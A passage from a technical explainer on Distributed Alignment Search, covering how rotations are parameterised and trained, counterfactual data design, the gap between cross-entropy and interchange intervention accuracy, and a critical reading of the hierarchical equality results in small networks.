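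The Cayley map cannot represent matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, but this also matters less for this reason. A half turn in two dimensions reverses both axes, so it gives the same intervention as no turn. In higher dimensions, some choice of signs for the rows always removes the eigenvalue of −1, so the map can represent every subspace. Training may still slow down if a run heads towards a matrix the map cannot represent.

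### How many numbers the subspace needs

A list of $k$ vectors with $d$ entries each has $dk$ numbers. Requiring each vector to have length one removes $k$ degrees of freedom, and requiring each pair to be perpendicular removes another $k(k-1)/2$. For a full matrix, where $k = d$, this leaves $d(d-1)/2$. If only the subspace the vectors span matters, rotating them within it changes nothing, which removes another $k(k-1)/2$ and leaves $k(d-k)$.

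| $d$ | $k$ | Full rotation | $k$ orthonormal vectors | Subspace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 120 | 92 | 64 |
| 768 | 64 | 294,528 | 47,072 | 45,056 |
| 768 | 256 | 294,528 | 163,712 | 131,072 |

With $d = 768$ and $k = 64$, about 85% of the full rotation's degrees of freedom have no effect on a swap of one variable. In one of the BERT experiments, two variables of 256 coordinates each share the matrix. A joint swap then depends on 196,608 of the 294,528 degrees of freedom, and the remaining third have no effect.

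This surplus is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the angles that Geiger and colleagues plotted for their learned matrices. Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes. In a large random starting matrix, the angles of these turns are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so about 94% of them exceed 10 degrees before training begins. Many of these turns don't affect the loss, and minimizing the loss doesn't require removing them.

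Merely reordering the neurons produces large angles too. If a variable is encoded only in the ninth neuron of a layer, the first row of $R$ must point along that neuron's axis, which is 90 degrees from the first neuron's.

The diagonal of $P$ measures the spread directly. Its $i$-th entry is the squared length of the projection of neuron $i$'s unit axis vector onto the subspace, and the entries always add up to $k$. If a variable with 256 of 768 coordinates is spread evenly over the layer, every entry is about one third rather than 0 or 1. Comparing each learned alignment with the nearest neuron-aligned one, as Geiger and colleagues do, also gives better evidence than the angles.

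### Learning only $k$ vectors

The simplest way to avoid most of the surplus is not to learn the other $d-k$ rows. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAVEL*, which tested whether interpretability methods can separate facts that a language model stores about the same thing, such as a city's country and its continent. They considered a full rotation of Llama2-7B's 4,096-activation hidden state too computationally demanding, so they learned only a matrix $W$ with $k$ orthonormal rows and used the projection form of the intervention, with $P = W^{\top}W$.

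A $k \times d$ matrix $W$ with orthonormal rows covers exactly the same interventions on one variable as the full rotation $R$. The first $k$ rows of any orthogonal $R$ can serve as $W$, and any $W$ can be extended to an orthogonal $R$ by adding $d-k$ perpendicular unit vectors as rows. In the adding network, the single row $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ can be completed with $(-1, 2)/\sqrt5$ or $(1, -2)/\sqrt5$, and the swap of $S$ is the same either way. The best possible loss is therefore the same for $W$ and $R$, though training them may follow different paths and stop at different subspaces.

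Joint swaps require the rows for all the variables to be perpendicular to one another, so a researcher has to train them as one matrix. If the researcher learns $W$ separately for each variable, the subspaces may overlap, and swapping one variable can then disturb another.

The shorter form saves more entries when $k$ is smaller. A full rotation of Llama2-7B's hidden state has 16.8 million entries. Huang and colleagues tried $k$ = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, for which $W$ has between 131,072 and 8.4 million entries. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 scored better than the smaller sizes, so the saving was often much less than $k$ = 32 would have given.

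The full matrix becomes impractical when researchers want to search several tokens at once. Geiger and colleagues estimate that it would need about 15.4 billion parameters to cover all of BERT's token positions in a layer, compared with 0.26 million for 512 activations. The larger figure seems to be ten times too low. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, which makes 393,216 activations, and the square of that is about 155 billion. A matrix with only $k = 256$ columns would need about 101 million parameters. PyTorch's default settings would undo much of this saving by storing a $d \times d$ base matrix, but users can turn the base off.

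pyvene, a library for interventions on neural networks, now offers both forms for DAS, with one class for a full rotation and another for a low-rank one. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.layers* describes both as having orthogonal initialisation. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) used the low-rank form to look for a subspace that distinguishes metaphorical from literal sentences in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They learned 16 or 32 vectors with Adam in 1,000 steps. The hidden state of their largest model has 8,192 activations, so 32 vectors have 262,144 entries, as many as a full rotation of 512 activations.

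LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, reuses the same orthonormal projection. It computes $h + R_k^{\top}(Wh + b - R_k h)$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $b$ is a learned vector.

The full rotation is still necessary when the subspace size $k$ is not fixed in advance. Boundless DAS, a variant that learns $k$ along with the rotation, moves a soft boundary along the rotated coordinates, so it needs all $d$ of them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, training at every second layer of their smaller models. For models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, they judged a search over layers with DAS computationally infeasible and instead swapped whole hidden states without a rotation.

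## The training objective and the counterfactual data

A parameterization keeps $R$ orthogonal, and training determines which rotation DAS uses. Training requires a loss that compares the network's output after a distributed intervention with the counterfactual label, and a set of examples to compute the loss on.

### The loss

For a single high-level variable $X$, the loss is

$$L(R) = -\sum_{b,\,s} \log p_R\big(M_{X \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big|\, b, s\big).$$

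The sum runs over pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The counterfactual label is $M_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$, and $p_R(\cdot \mid b, s)$ is the network's probability distribution over outputs after the distributed intervention. Each pair adds the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the counterfactual label. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30.

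The training objective is a cross-entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Geiger and colleagues write it in its general form, but a deterministic high-level model puts all its probability on one output, so only one term remains for each pair of inputs. With two variables and two sources, the sum is over triples of one base input and two source inputs. The adding task has a billion such triples, so training uses a random sample.

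Training changes only $R$. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so the loss can fall only if $R$ selects a more suitable subspace. The researcher must first choose the hypothesis, the layer, the position within the layer (in a language model, usually one token), and the subspace size $k$ for each variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) compares locations by fitting a separate one-dimensional subspace for every candidate layer and token. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), learns the subspace sizes as well as the rotation by minimising the same cross-entropy.

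The loss depends on the hidden state only through the final output, so it doesn't specify which values of the rotated coordinates should stand for True and which for False. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that DAS mostly ignores this mapping and treats a low loss as sufficient evidence that it exists.

### The training loop

Training repeats these steps, usually on a batch of examples at once:

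1. Draw a base and a source, and choose the variable to swap.
2. Run the high-level model with that swap to get the counterfactual label.
3. Compute $R$ from its free numbers.
4. Carry out the distributed intervention with this $R$, and compute the loss from the network's output.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the free numbers, and update only those.

To follow the gradient in step 5, start at the output. The later layers' weights don't change, but the chain rule still carries derivatives back through them to the altered hidden state. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_{\text{new}}$, and let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$. Since $h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^{\top}R_k\Delta$, the gradient for one pair is

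$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_k} = R_k\,(\Delta u^{\top} + u\,\Delta^{\top}).$$

The chain rule then converts the gradient with respect to $R$ into a gradient with respect to the free parameters that determine $R$. Backpropagation stops there because neither $h_{\text{base}}$ nor $h_{\text{source}}$ depends on $R$.

In the formula, the vector $u$ describes which changes to the hidden state would affect the loss, and $\Delta$ describes how the two inputs differ. If either is zero, the pair of inputs has no influence on the rotation.

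We can check this on the two-neuron AND network from earlier. Take the base [0, 1] and the source [1, 1], and start with the first neuron's axis, $v = (1, 0)$. The difference $\Delta$ is (0.94, 0.34). The output $y$ rises by one for each unit of either neuron, so its gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$0.94 \times (1, 1) + 1 \times (0.94, 0.34) = (1.88, 1.28).$$

Because $v$ must keep length one, only the second entry, which is at right angles to $v$, matters. Turning the axis towards the second neuron raises $y$ by 1.28 per radian, or about 0.022 per degree. The swap currently gives $y = -0.26$ and the counterfactual label is True, so the gradient turns the axis in the right direction.

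Stanford NLP's *Boundless DAS* tutorial freezes the language model with one line of code that switches off its gradients. It passes the optimiser only the parameters of the rotation and the subspace boundaries.

### Making counterfactual examples

Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the counterfactual label. The high-level model computes the label, so researchers can generate as many examples as the inputs allow without annotating them.

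In the hierarchical equality task, the answer is True when the left and right pairs are both equal or both unequal. Take the base (A, A, B, C), whose left pair is equal and whose right pair isn't. The first source is (D, E, F, F), with an unequal left pair, and the second is (G, G, H, H), with an equal right pair. The high-level model gives these labels:

| Swap | Left pair | Right pair | Label |
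|---|---|---|---|
| none | equal | unequal | False |
| left variable, from the first source | unequal | unequal | True |
| right variable, from the second source | equal | equal | True |
| both variables, one from each source | unequal | equal | False |

For hypotheses with two variables, Geiger and colleagues choose at random between swapping in one variable's value from one source and swapping in both values from two sources. A single swap tests whether the other variable keeps its base value, and a joint swap tests whether both can take new values at once. Geiger's tutorial labels each example with a number for its swap type and fills the unused source slot with zeros when an example has only one source.

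The sources should also differ from the base in the values that the swap should leave unchanged. In the adding network, the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 5) give a counterfactual label of 14 for a swap of $S = x + y$. But replacing the entire hidden state also gives 14, because both inputs have the same third number, $w$. If every training pair were like this, the loss would not push the subspace for $S$ to exclude $w$. With the source (4, 5, 6), the label is still 14, but replacing the entire hidden state gives 15, which the loss penalises.

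Label balance matters because the rotation can lower the loss by making one answer more likely on every input. In hierarchical equality, randomly drawn objects almost never match, so both pairs would usually be unequal and nearly every label would be True, with or without a swap. Geiger's tutorial avoids this by drawing the four combinations of equal and unequal pairs equally often. Wu and colleagues saw what can happen with unbalanced labels when they ran Boundless DAS on a language model with random weights, using a yes-or-no task about prices. The best subspace reached an IIA of 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the more common answer. Where IIA was near that chance level, the swap shifted probability to "yes" or "no" but didn't distinguish between them.

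The share of training pairs in which the swap should change the answer also matters. Arora (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Probes*, trains DAS on sentences such as "James walked because", after which a language model predicts "he" or "she". Only 47 male and 10 female names pass the tutorial's filter, so the code picks the gender first and then a name, which keeps the labels balanced. The base and source always have different genders, so a swap that does nothing scores 0%. But such a dataset never tests whether the output stays the same when it should. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds pairs in which the base and source have the same value for the variable, so the output should not change.

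### Why training uses the loss and not IIA

Researchers report IIA, but gradient descent cannot maximise it directly. IIA counts correct answers, and a small change to the rotation usually leaves that count unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so the optimiser cannot use it to improve the rotation.

The AND network makes this visible because its rotation has a single parameter. Let the swap direction for the first variable be $v = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. At $\varphi = 0$ this is the first neuron, and at 20 degrees it is the axis that holds exactly $x_1$. If $\Delta x_1$ and $\Delta x_2$ are the source's inputs minus the base's, the output after the swap is

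$$y_{\text{new}} = y_{\text{base}} + (\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)\big[\Delta x_1\cos(\varphi - 20^\circ) + \Delta x_2\sin(\varphi - 20^\circ)\big].$$

Two of the 16 pairs limit the range of angles that give a perfect score. With the base [0, 1] and the source [1, 1], the answer should be True, so we need

$$-1.202 + (\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)\cos(\varphi - 20^\circ) > 0,$$

which holds only above 13.8 degrees (up to 51 degrees). With the base [1, 1] and the source [1, 0], the answer should also be True, and

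$$0.079 - (\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)\sin(\varphi - 20^\circ) > 0$$

requires an angle below 23.5 degrees. The other 14 pairs are correct throughout this range, so IIA is flat at 100% from 13.8 to 23.5 degrees. It is also flat from −5.3 to 13.8 degrees, at 15 pairs out of 16, so a search that started at the first neuron would get no signal from IIA.

Adding swaps of the second variable wouldn't narrow the range, because the set already contains equivalent pairs. The two axes span the whole hidden state, so putting the source's second coordinate into the base gives the same state as putting the base's first coordinate into the source.

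To compute the cross-entropy, we also need probabilities. Suppose the network's probability of True is $1/(1 + e^{-y})$. The table gives the mean loss over the 16 pairs, first with $y$ as it is and then with $y$ multiplied by 10, which changes no answer but makes the network more confident:

| $\varphi$ | Pairs correct | Mean loss | Mean loss with $10y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15 | 0.384 | 0.217 |
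| 10° | 15 | 0.377 | 0.107 |
| 16° | 16 | 0.379 | 0.086 |
| 20° | 16 | 0.384 | 0.095 |
| 45° | 12 | 0.459 | 0.842 |

The loss changes smoothly with the angle, so gradient descent can minimize it. With $y$ unscaled, however, the loss is lowest at 9.9 degrees, where one pair is still wrong. That pair's output is just below zero (−0.06), so the error adds little to the loss, and moving away from 20 degrees makes several of the other answers more confident. Weighting True and False equally only moves the minimum to about 10.5 degrees. Replacing $y$ with $10y$ moves it to 16.3 degrees, where all pairs are correct, and it approaches 20 degrees as the multiplier grows. The cross-entropy is a trainable substitute for IIA, but the two can have different optima.

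Cross-entropy also differs from IIA in that it keeps falling after the answer is already correct. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how far a swap moves the log odds, the difference between the network's scores for the source's answer and the base's answer. They trained one-dimensional DAS on the last hidden state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In a small language model reading film reviews, swapping along the learned direction moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole state did. This can happen because the rest of the difference between the two states may push the output the other way. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, using a squared error that targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effect came close to that target across their fourteen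 models. IIA can miss such an excess because it counts a barely correct answer and an exaggerated one alike.

### Local optima and the best of several runs

In the one-angle example, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from almost any starting angle. The loss for a rotation with hundreds or thousands of free parameters may have many local minima, which is why Geiger and colleagues reported the best of several runs.

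They used three random seeds for each rotation, as Wu and colleagues did later. Wu and colleagues argue that the lowest point of the loss corresponds to the best attainable alignment, so a run that stops elsewhere reflects a failure of the search. Their argument supports taking the best run as evidence that a good subspace exists, but it doesn't justify choosing the run and measuring its score on the same examples, because that run may have scored highest partly by chance.

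*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in written addition. It selects the best of three seeds on 256 tuning pairs, then tests that seed on 64 new pairs. The intervention produced the exact counterfactual answer for one of the new pairs in one version of the model and for eight in the other, so even the best seed gave little support for the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues report both the maximum and the mean over ten seeds in their main experiment, which shows how much the result depends on the seed.

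A better starting point can also help. To stabilise training, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) starts the subspace inside the directions that account for at least 90% of the variance in the hidden states. It also tunes the learning rate, batch size and training length on one task, then uses the chosen settings for the rest. If a study skips such checks, a low IIA could mean either that the network doesn't hold the variable at that place or that training failed to find it.

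### Two neighbouring methods

DAS takes its loss from interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced to make a network implement a high-level model. DAS instead tests whether the network already implements it. In the earlier method, the researcher fixes the alignment and trains the network's weights until swaps have the predicted effects, so the gradient continues back past the swap and reaches the earlier layers' weights through both the base run and the source run.

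Their example is another two-neuron network for AND:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

The network answers all four inputs correctly, but swapping its neurons gives the right answer in only 26 of 32 cases, an IIA of 81.25%. For example, with the base [0, 1] and the source [1, 0], swapping the first neuron gives $0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05$. This output means False, but the counterfactual label is True. A single update to the weights raises the output to 0.13 and the IIA to 100%.

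DAS could not have achieved that on the original network. No axis brings the output for this pair above zero, and the best rotation, with one coordinate for each variable, gets 28 of the 32 cases right. In the *pyvene* library, the two methods differ mainly in whether the model's gradients are enabled. *pyvene* (2024) shows interchange intervention training with them enabled, while DAS disables them.

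A linear probe leaves the network fixed, as DAS does, and also learns a direction in the hidden state. But its training target is the variable's value, and its loss never involves the later layers, which is why a probe also detects information that the network doesn't use. Arora compared the two on the pronoun task, with a one-dimensional subspace, 100 training pairs and 50 test pairs. The model, Pythia-70M, has six layers, numbered from 0:

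| Layer | Token | Probe accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the name | 100% | 98% |
| 0 | "walked" | 99% | 0% |
| 3 | the name | 100% | 52% |
| 3 | "because" | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | the name | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | "walked" | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | "because" | 100% | 98% |

The probe reads the gender almost perfectly at every place in the table. The swaps show that the prediction depends on the name's hidden state in the first layers and on the state at "because" from layer 4 onwards. In those later layers, the gender is still present at the name and at "walked", but swapping it there has no effect on the pronoun. In layer 3, no single token gives a high IIA. Arora suggests that the gender is spread over several tokens in that layer, so a search confined to one token can't capture it.

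## Hierarchical equality in a small network

The first trained network that Geiger and colleagues examined with DAS solves the hierarchical equality task. If the left pair is $(w, x)$ and the right pair is $(y, z)$, the correct answer is the truth value of

$$(w = x) = (y = z).$$

The obvious way to solve the task is to judge whether the items in each pair are equal and then compare the two judgements. A network with perfect accuracy may or may not work this way, so the task suits the method.

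The task comes from research on animal cognition. In 1983, the psychologist David Premack suggested that reasoning about relations between relations might be a form of symbolic abstraction that requires language. In 1997, Thompson, Oden and Boysen reported that chimpanzees trained on simple same-or-different judgements could do such a task, while chimpanzees without that training failed. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, gave the task to networks with no built-in operation for equality. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best accuracy, and it generalised to objects it had never seen. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000. Geiger and colleagues suspected that one layer was too shallow for the network to work out each pair's equality before comparing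 the two. But they measured only the networks' answers, which can't show whether the deeper network does this.

For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons each. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The network then computes two scores, one for True and one for False, as weighted sums of the third layer's outputs. Each object is a vector of random numbers. In Geiger's tutorial version, each object has four numbers, so the input of four objects has 16 numbers.

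After training on 1.92 million labelled examples, the network answered every example correctly in both the training data and a test set with new vectors. Geiger and colleagues then froze its weights and, for each hypothesis, generated 640,000 counterfactual examples to train the rotation and 19,200 to test it. They used batches of 6,400 and at most ten passes through the data, so no rotation received more than 1,000 updates.

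### Three hypotheses that give the same answers

They tested three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Both equalities.** One variable records whether $w = x$, another records whether $y = z$, and the output compares them.
- **Left equality.** The only intermediate variable records whether $w = x$. The last step handles everything else at once.
- **Identity of the first object.** The only intermediate variable is a copy of $w$. The last step does all the comparing.

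Swaps can distinguish the last of these from the other two. For example, the base (A, B, C, C) has the label False. Its left pair is unequal, and so is the left pair of the source (B, D, E, F), so swapping in the source's left equality leaves the counterfactual label False. Swapping in the source's first object instead gives (B, B, C, C), whose label is True.

The first two models do not compete in this way, because a network that implements both equalities also implements the left one. Both models predict the same result for every swap of the left variable, and the first also makes predictions about the right one. A higher score for both equalities than for the left equality alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the first model.

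### Two baselines restricted to neurons

To find out whether the rotation was necessary, Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two neuron-aligned alternatives, neither of which involves further training.

The brute-force search assigns each variable a window of $k$ adjacent neurons, slides the windows along the layer without overlap, and keeps the placement with the highest IIA. It took 31 seconds for 32 candidates, compared with 502 seconds for DAS, but it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of neurons.

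The other baseline starts from the best learned rotation and rounds it to whole neurons. The algorithm finds the entry of $R$ with the largest absolute value, assigns its rotated coordinate to its neuron, crosses out its row and column, and repeats until every coordinate has a neuron. The result is a permutation of the neurons, possibly with some signs reversed. In the adding network from earlier, the axis for $S$ has the entries 0.89 and 0.45, so the algorithm would assign $S$ to the first neuron. Swapping that neuron gave 10.8 instead of 14, so the alignment would no longer be perfect after rounding.

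### The results

The table gives the IIA for each hypothesis and layer. The first six columns of scores are for DAS, with layers of 16 or 32 neurons and different subspace sizes $k$. The last two are for the neuron-aligned baselines.

| Hypothesis and layer | 16 neurons, $k = 1$ | 16 neurons, $k = 2$ | 16 neurons, $k = 8$ | 32 neurons, $k = 2$ | 32 neurons, $k = 4$ | 32 neurons, $k = 16$ | Brute-force windows | Rounded rotation |
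|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, layer 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Both equalities, layer 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both equalities, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Left equality, layer 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Left equality, layer 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
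| Left equality, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| First object, layer 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| First object, layer 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| First object, layer 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The data are balanced, so chance is about 0.5.

In layer 1, DAS finds both equalities with an accuracy of 0.88 using one coordinate per variable and 1.00 using eight. Swapping neurons reaches at most 0.73. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the step-by-step solution and that its variables are spread across neurons.

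The identity model stays near chance in every layer and at every size. The hand-built network from earlier suggests why. Its first layer stores only differences, such as $\max(w - x, 0)$, so the sources (4, 1, 6, 6) and (9, 6, 6, 6) produce the same hidden state, (3, 0, 0, 0). If the base is (1, 4, 2, 7), swapping in the 4 from the first source should make the left pair equal and the answer False, while swapping in the 9 from the second should leave the answer True. Because the two source states are identical, no rotation can produce both results.

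The trained network does not necessarily discard the objects so completely. Sutter and colleagues found no inputs with identical hidden states among 1.28 million samples in their own version of the network. So the first object may still be recoverable from the hidden state, but not as a set of rotated coordinates that can be swapped independently of the rest.

### How strong the result in layer 1 is

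The perfect score comes from a setting in which the two variables take up the whole layer, eight coordinates each out of 16. If $P$ is the projection onto the left variable's subspace, every swap then has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_1 + (I - P)\,h_2,$$

where the left part comes from one input and the right part from another. In a swap of the left variable, $h_1$ is the source and $h_2$ is the base. In a swap of the right variable, the roles are reversed. In a joint swap, both are sources and nothing of the base remains. The label is always True when the left pair of the first input and the right pair of the second are both equal or both unequal. The three types of swap are therefore the same test, and joint swaps add nothing.

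This test is still demanding, because an arbitrary division of the layer into halves would mix the two pairs. But it doesn't show what each half contains. If each object has four numbers, as in the tutorial, eight coordinates are just enough to hold $w$ and $x$ themselves, and a subspace that stored both objects unchanged would pass every swap. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the left variable's subspace, but the rotation failed to isolate the first object.

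The scores at smaller sizes support the same conclusion. With $k = 2$, the two variables together use only four of the 16 coordinates and the other 12 come from the base, yet IIA is still 0.97. Two coordinates can hold only two weighted sums of the activations, which leaves little room for a full copy of both objects. These coordinates probably hold something like the size of the difference between $w$ and $x$, as in the hand-built network, rather than True or False. A layer that takes weighted sums and cuts off negative values can measure a difference, but it can't produce a sharp yes-or-no answer for inputs that differ only slightly. Storing the size of the difference might also explain some of the errors at $k = 1$, since a small difference is easy to mistake for equality.

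By the equation for $h_{\text{new}}$, two scores in the table are also inconsistent. With 16 neurons and $k = 8$, training on the left equality alone is the same problem as training on both equalities. Each takes one subspace of eight coordinates from the source and the other eight from the base, and compares the source's left pair with the base's right pair. A rotation that scores 1.00 on both equalities should therefore score 1.00 on the left equality alone, but the table reports 0.90. If both figures come from the same trained network, the lower score is due to a failure of the search and is not evidence about the network. The same argument applies at 32 neurons and $k = 16$, where both scores are 0.99.

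Layer 3 shows another sign of this. For the left equality, brute force scores 0.57 and DAS only 0.50. Swapping neurons is a special case of the rotated swap, so the best rotation can't score lower than the best window of the same size. The paper's general statement that DAS finds better alignments than brute force for all three models therefore doesn't hold for every layer, and a DAS score is best read as a lower bound on the best rotation's score.

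Two features of the reporting are lesser concerns. The scores are for the training data, according to the table's caption, but a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 degrees of freedom, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples, and Sutter and colleagues saw a similar pattern on held-out data. Reporting the best of three runs also inflates the figure very little, because sampling error is well below one percentage point with this many examples, but it doesn't show how often the search failed.

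### How weak the baselines are

The comparison with neurons is less reliable than the DAS scores. Two windows of eight adjacent neurons fit into a layer of 16 in only two ways, with the left variable assigned to the first half and the right variable to the second, or the reverse. So in the setting where DAS scored 1.00, the brute-force search had only two candidates, and neither was more likely to be right than any other division of the layer.

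A complete search was possible here. There are 12,870 ways to assign eight of the 16 neurons to the left variable and the other eight to the right. At the speed Geiger and colleagues report, about one second per candidate, testing them all would take roughly three and a half hours. With one neuron per variable, there are 240 candidates, which would take about four minutes. The 19-year estimate applies only to the 32-neuron layer. The paper does not report a complete search of the smaller network, so the best score achievable there with whole neurons is unknown.

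The best assignment of whole neurons scores at least 0.73, because the rounded rotation is itself such an assignment. This beats the 0.60 from brute force and confirms that the windows missed better sets. The same nine brute-force scores also appear, in the same order, in the paper's table for BERT, a different network on a different task, so at least one of the two sets of scores is almost certainly an error.

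Rounding can also miss good sets of neurons, because it depends on parts of $R$ that have no effect on the intervention. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a variable has one coordinate with the axis (0.70, 0.60, 0.39). The first neuron is the natural choice for it. The two leftover rows of $R$ might be

$$(0.71,\ -0.59,\ -0.38) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,\ 0.54,\ -0.84).$$

The algorithm picks the largest entries first, so it assigns the third neuron to the last row, the first neuron to the row that begins with 0.71, and the remaining second neuron to the variable. Rotating the two leftover axes within their plane would leave every swap unchanged, but the algorithm could then assign the first neuron to the variable again.

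The projection $P$ offers a rule without this defect. Let $D_T$ be the diagonal matrix with ones for the neurons in a set $T$ of size $k$. The sum of the squared differences between the entries of $P$ and $D_T$ is

$$\lVert P - D_T \rVert^2 = 2k - 2\sum_{i \in T} P_{ii},$$

so for a single variable the closest set consists of the $k$ neurons with the largest diagonal entries of $P$. Even that set need not have the highest IIA, since it is the closest to one learned subspace and other subspaces may work equally well.

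The gap between 1.00 and 0.73 therefore shows that rotations found an alignment that two quick methods restricted to neurons did not. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that no set of neurons in this layer would give an equally good alignment.

### Why the scores fall in later layers

IIA for both equalities drops from 1.00 in layer 1 to 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 in layer 3 of the smaller network. No rotation could have scored well in layer 3, whatever information the layer holds, so the low score there doesn't show that the layer has lost the two variables.

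The network's answer depends on which of its two output scores is larger. The difference between them is a weighted sum of the activations in layer 3 plus a constant, $u^{\top}h + c$, and a positive value means True. After a swap of the left variable, this becomes

$$u^{\top}h_{\text{new}} + c = \underbrace{u^{\top}P\,h_{\text{source}}}_{\beta} + \underbrace{u^{\top}(I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + c}_{\alpha}.$$

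The source contributes one number, $\beta$, the base contributes another, $\alpha$, and the network adds them. Now choose two sources, one with an equal left pair and one with an unequal left pair, and two bases, one with an equal right pair and one with an unequal right pair. The four swaps have these labels:

| Source's left pair | Base's right pair | Label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | True | $\beta_{=} + \alpha_{=} > 0$ |
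| unequal | unequal | True | $\beta_{\neq} + \alpha_{\neq} > 0$ |
| equal | unequal | False | $\beta_{=} + \alpha_{\neq} \le 0$ |
| unequal | equal | False | $\beta_{\neq} + \alpha_{=} \le 0$ |

Adding the two requirements for True gives $\beta_{=} + \beta_{\neq} + \alpha_{=} + \alpha_{\neq} > 0$. Adding the two for False requires the same sum to be zero or less. These conditions contradict each other, so at most three of the four swaps can succeed, and when the four cases are equally common, IIA in layer 3 cannot exceed 75%. The limit holds for every rotation and every $k$, and also for joint swaps, where the second source takes the place of the base and any leftover coordinates only add a constant. For the same reason, a single layer of weighted sums can't compute "exclusive or".

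The hand-built network illustrates the limit with actual numbers. Its second layer is the last before the output. It contains the left gap $|w - x|$ and the right gap $|y - z|$ as separate neurons, next to two neurons for the positive part of their difference in each direction. For the base (1, 4, 2, 7), the gaps are 3 and 5, and the layer holds

$$\big(\max(3 - 5, 0),\ \max(5 - 3, 0),\ 3,\ 5\big) = (0, 2, 3, 5).$$

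The output adds the first two values, subtracts the last two, and multiplies the total by a factor just below 1. In this network a positive result means False, and here the result is about −6, so the answer is True. A source with an equal left pair has a left gap of 0, and swapping this in should change the answer to False. But the state becomes (0, 2, 0, 5), the result is about −3, and the answer is still True. The neuron for the left gap has the correct value, but the second neuron still holds a comparison made with the old gap. The same swap works in the first layer because the network makes the comparison after the swap.

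The left equality can be read directly from that neuron in the second layer, and the network does use it. A layer so close to the output can therefore have a low IIA even when it clearly contains the variable. The low score reflects that the network has already compared the pairs. A trained network with perfect accuracy must have compared them by layer 3, because the remaining weighted sums can't do it.

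The 75% limit doesn't explain scores as low as 0.50, but they would occur if layer 3 held little more than the final answer. The source's contribution $\beta$ would then depend only on whether its two pairs agree, which, in balanced data, is unrelated to whether its left pair is equal. But failed searches could produce the same scores, and the brute-force figure of 0.57 for the left equality, if correct, would mean that layer 3 holds some information about the left pair. Sutter and colleagues found the same drop with orthogonal maps but not with nonlinear ones, to which the limit does not apply.

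Layer 2 is harder to interpret. Another ReLU layer follows it, so the comparison could still take place afterwards, and the architecture allows a perfect score. DAS reaches at most 0.57 with 16 neurons and 0.67 with 32. The network may have begun comparing the pairs in this layer, as the hand-built one does in its second. Alternatively, it may represent the two equalities in a way that no linear subspace can separate, or all three runs may have missed a better rotation. The scores in the table aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

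## Natural language inference in BERT, and splitting a learned subspace

Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. The examples came from Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), an English dataset that Geiger and colleagues had built by hand in 2020. The two sentences in each example differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other.

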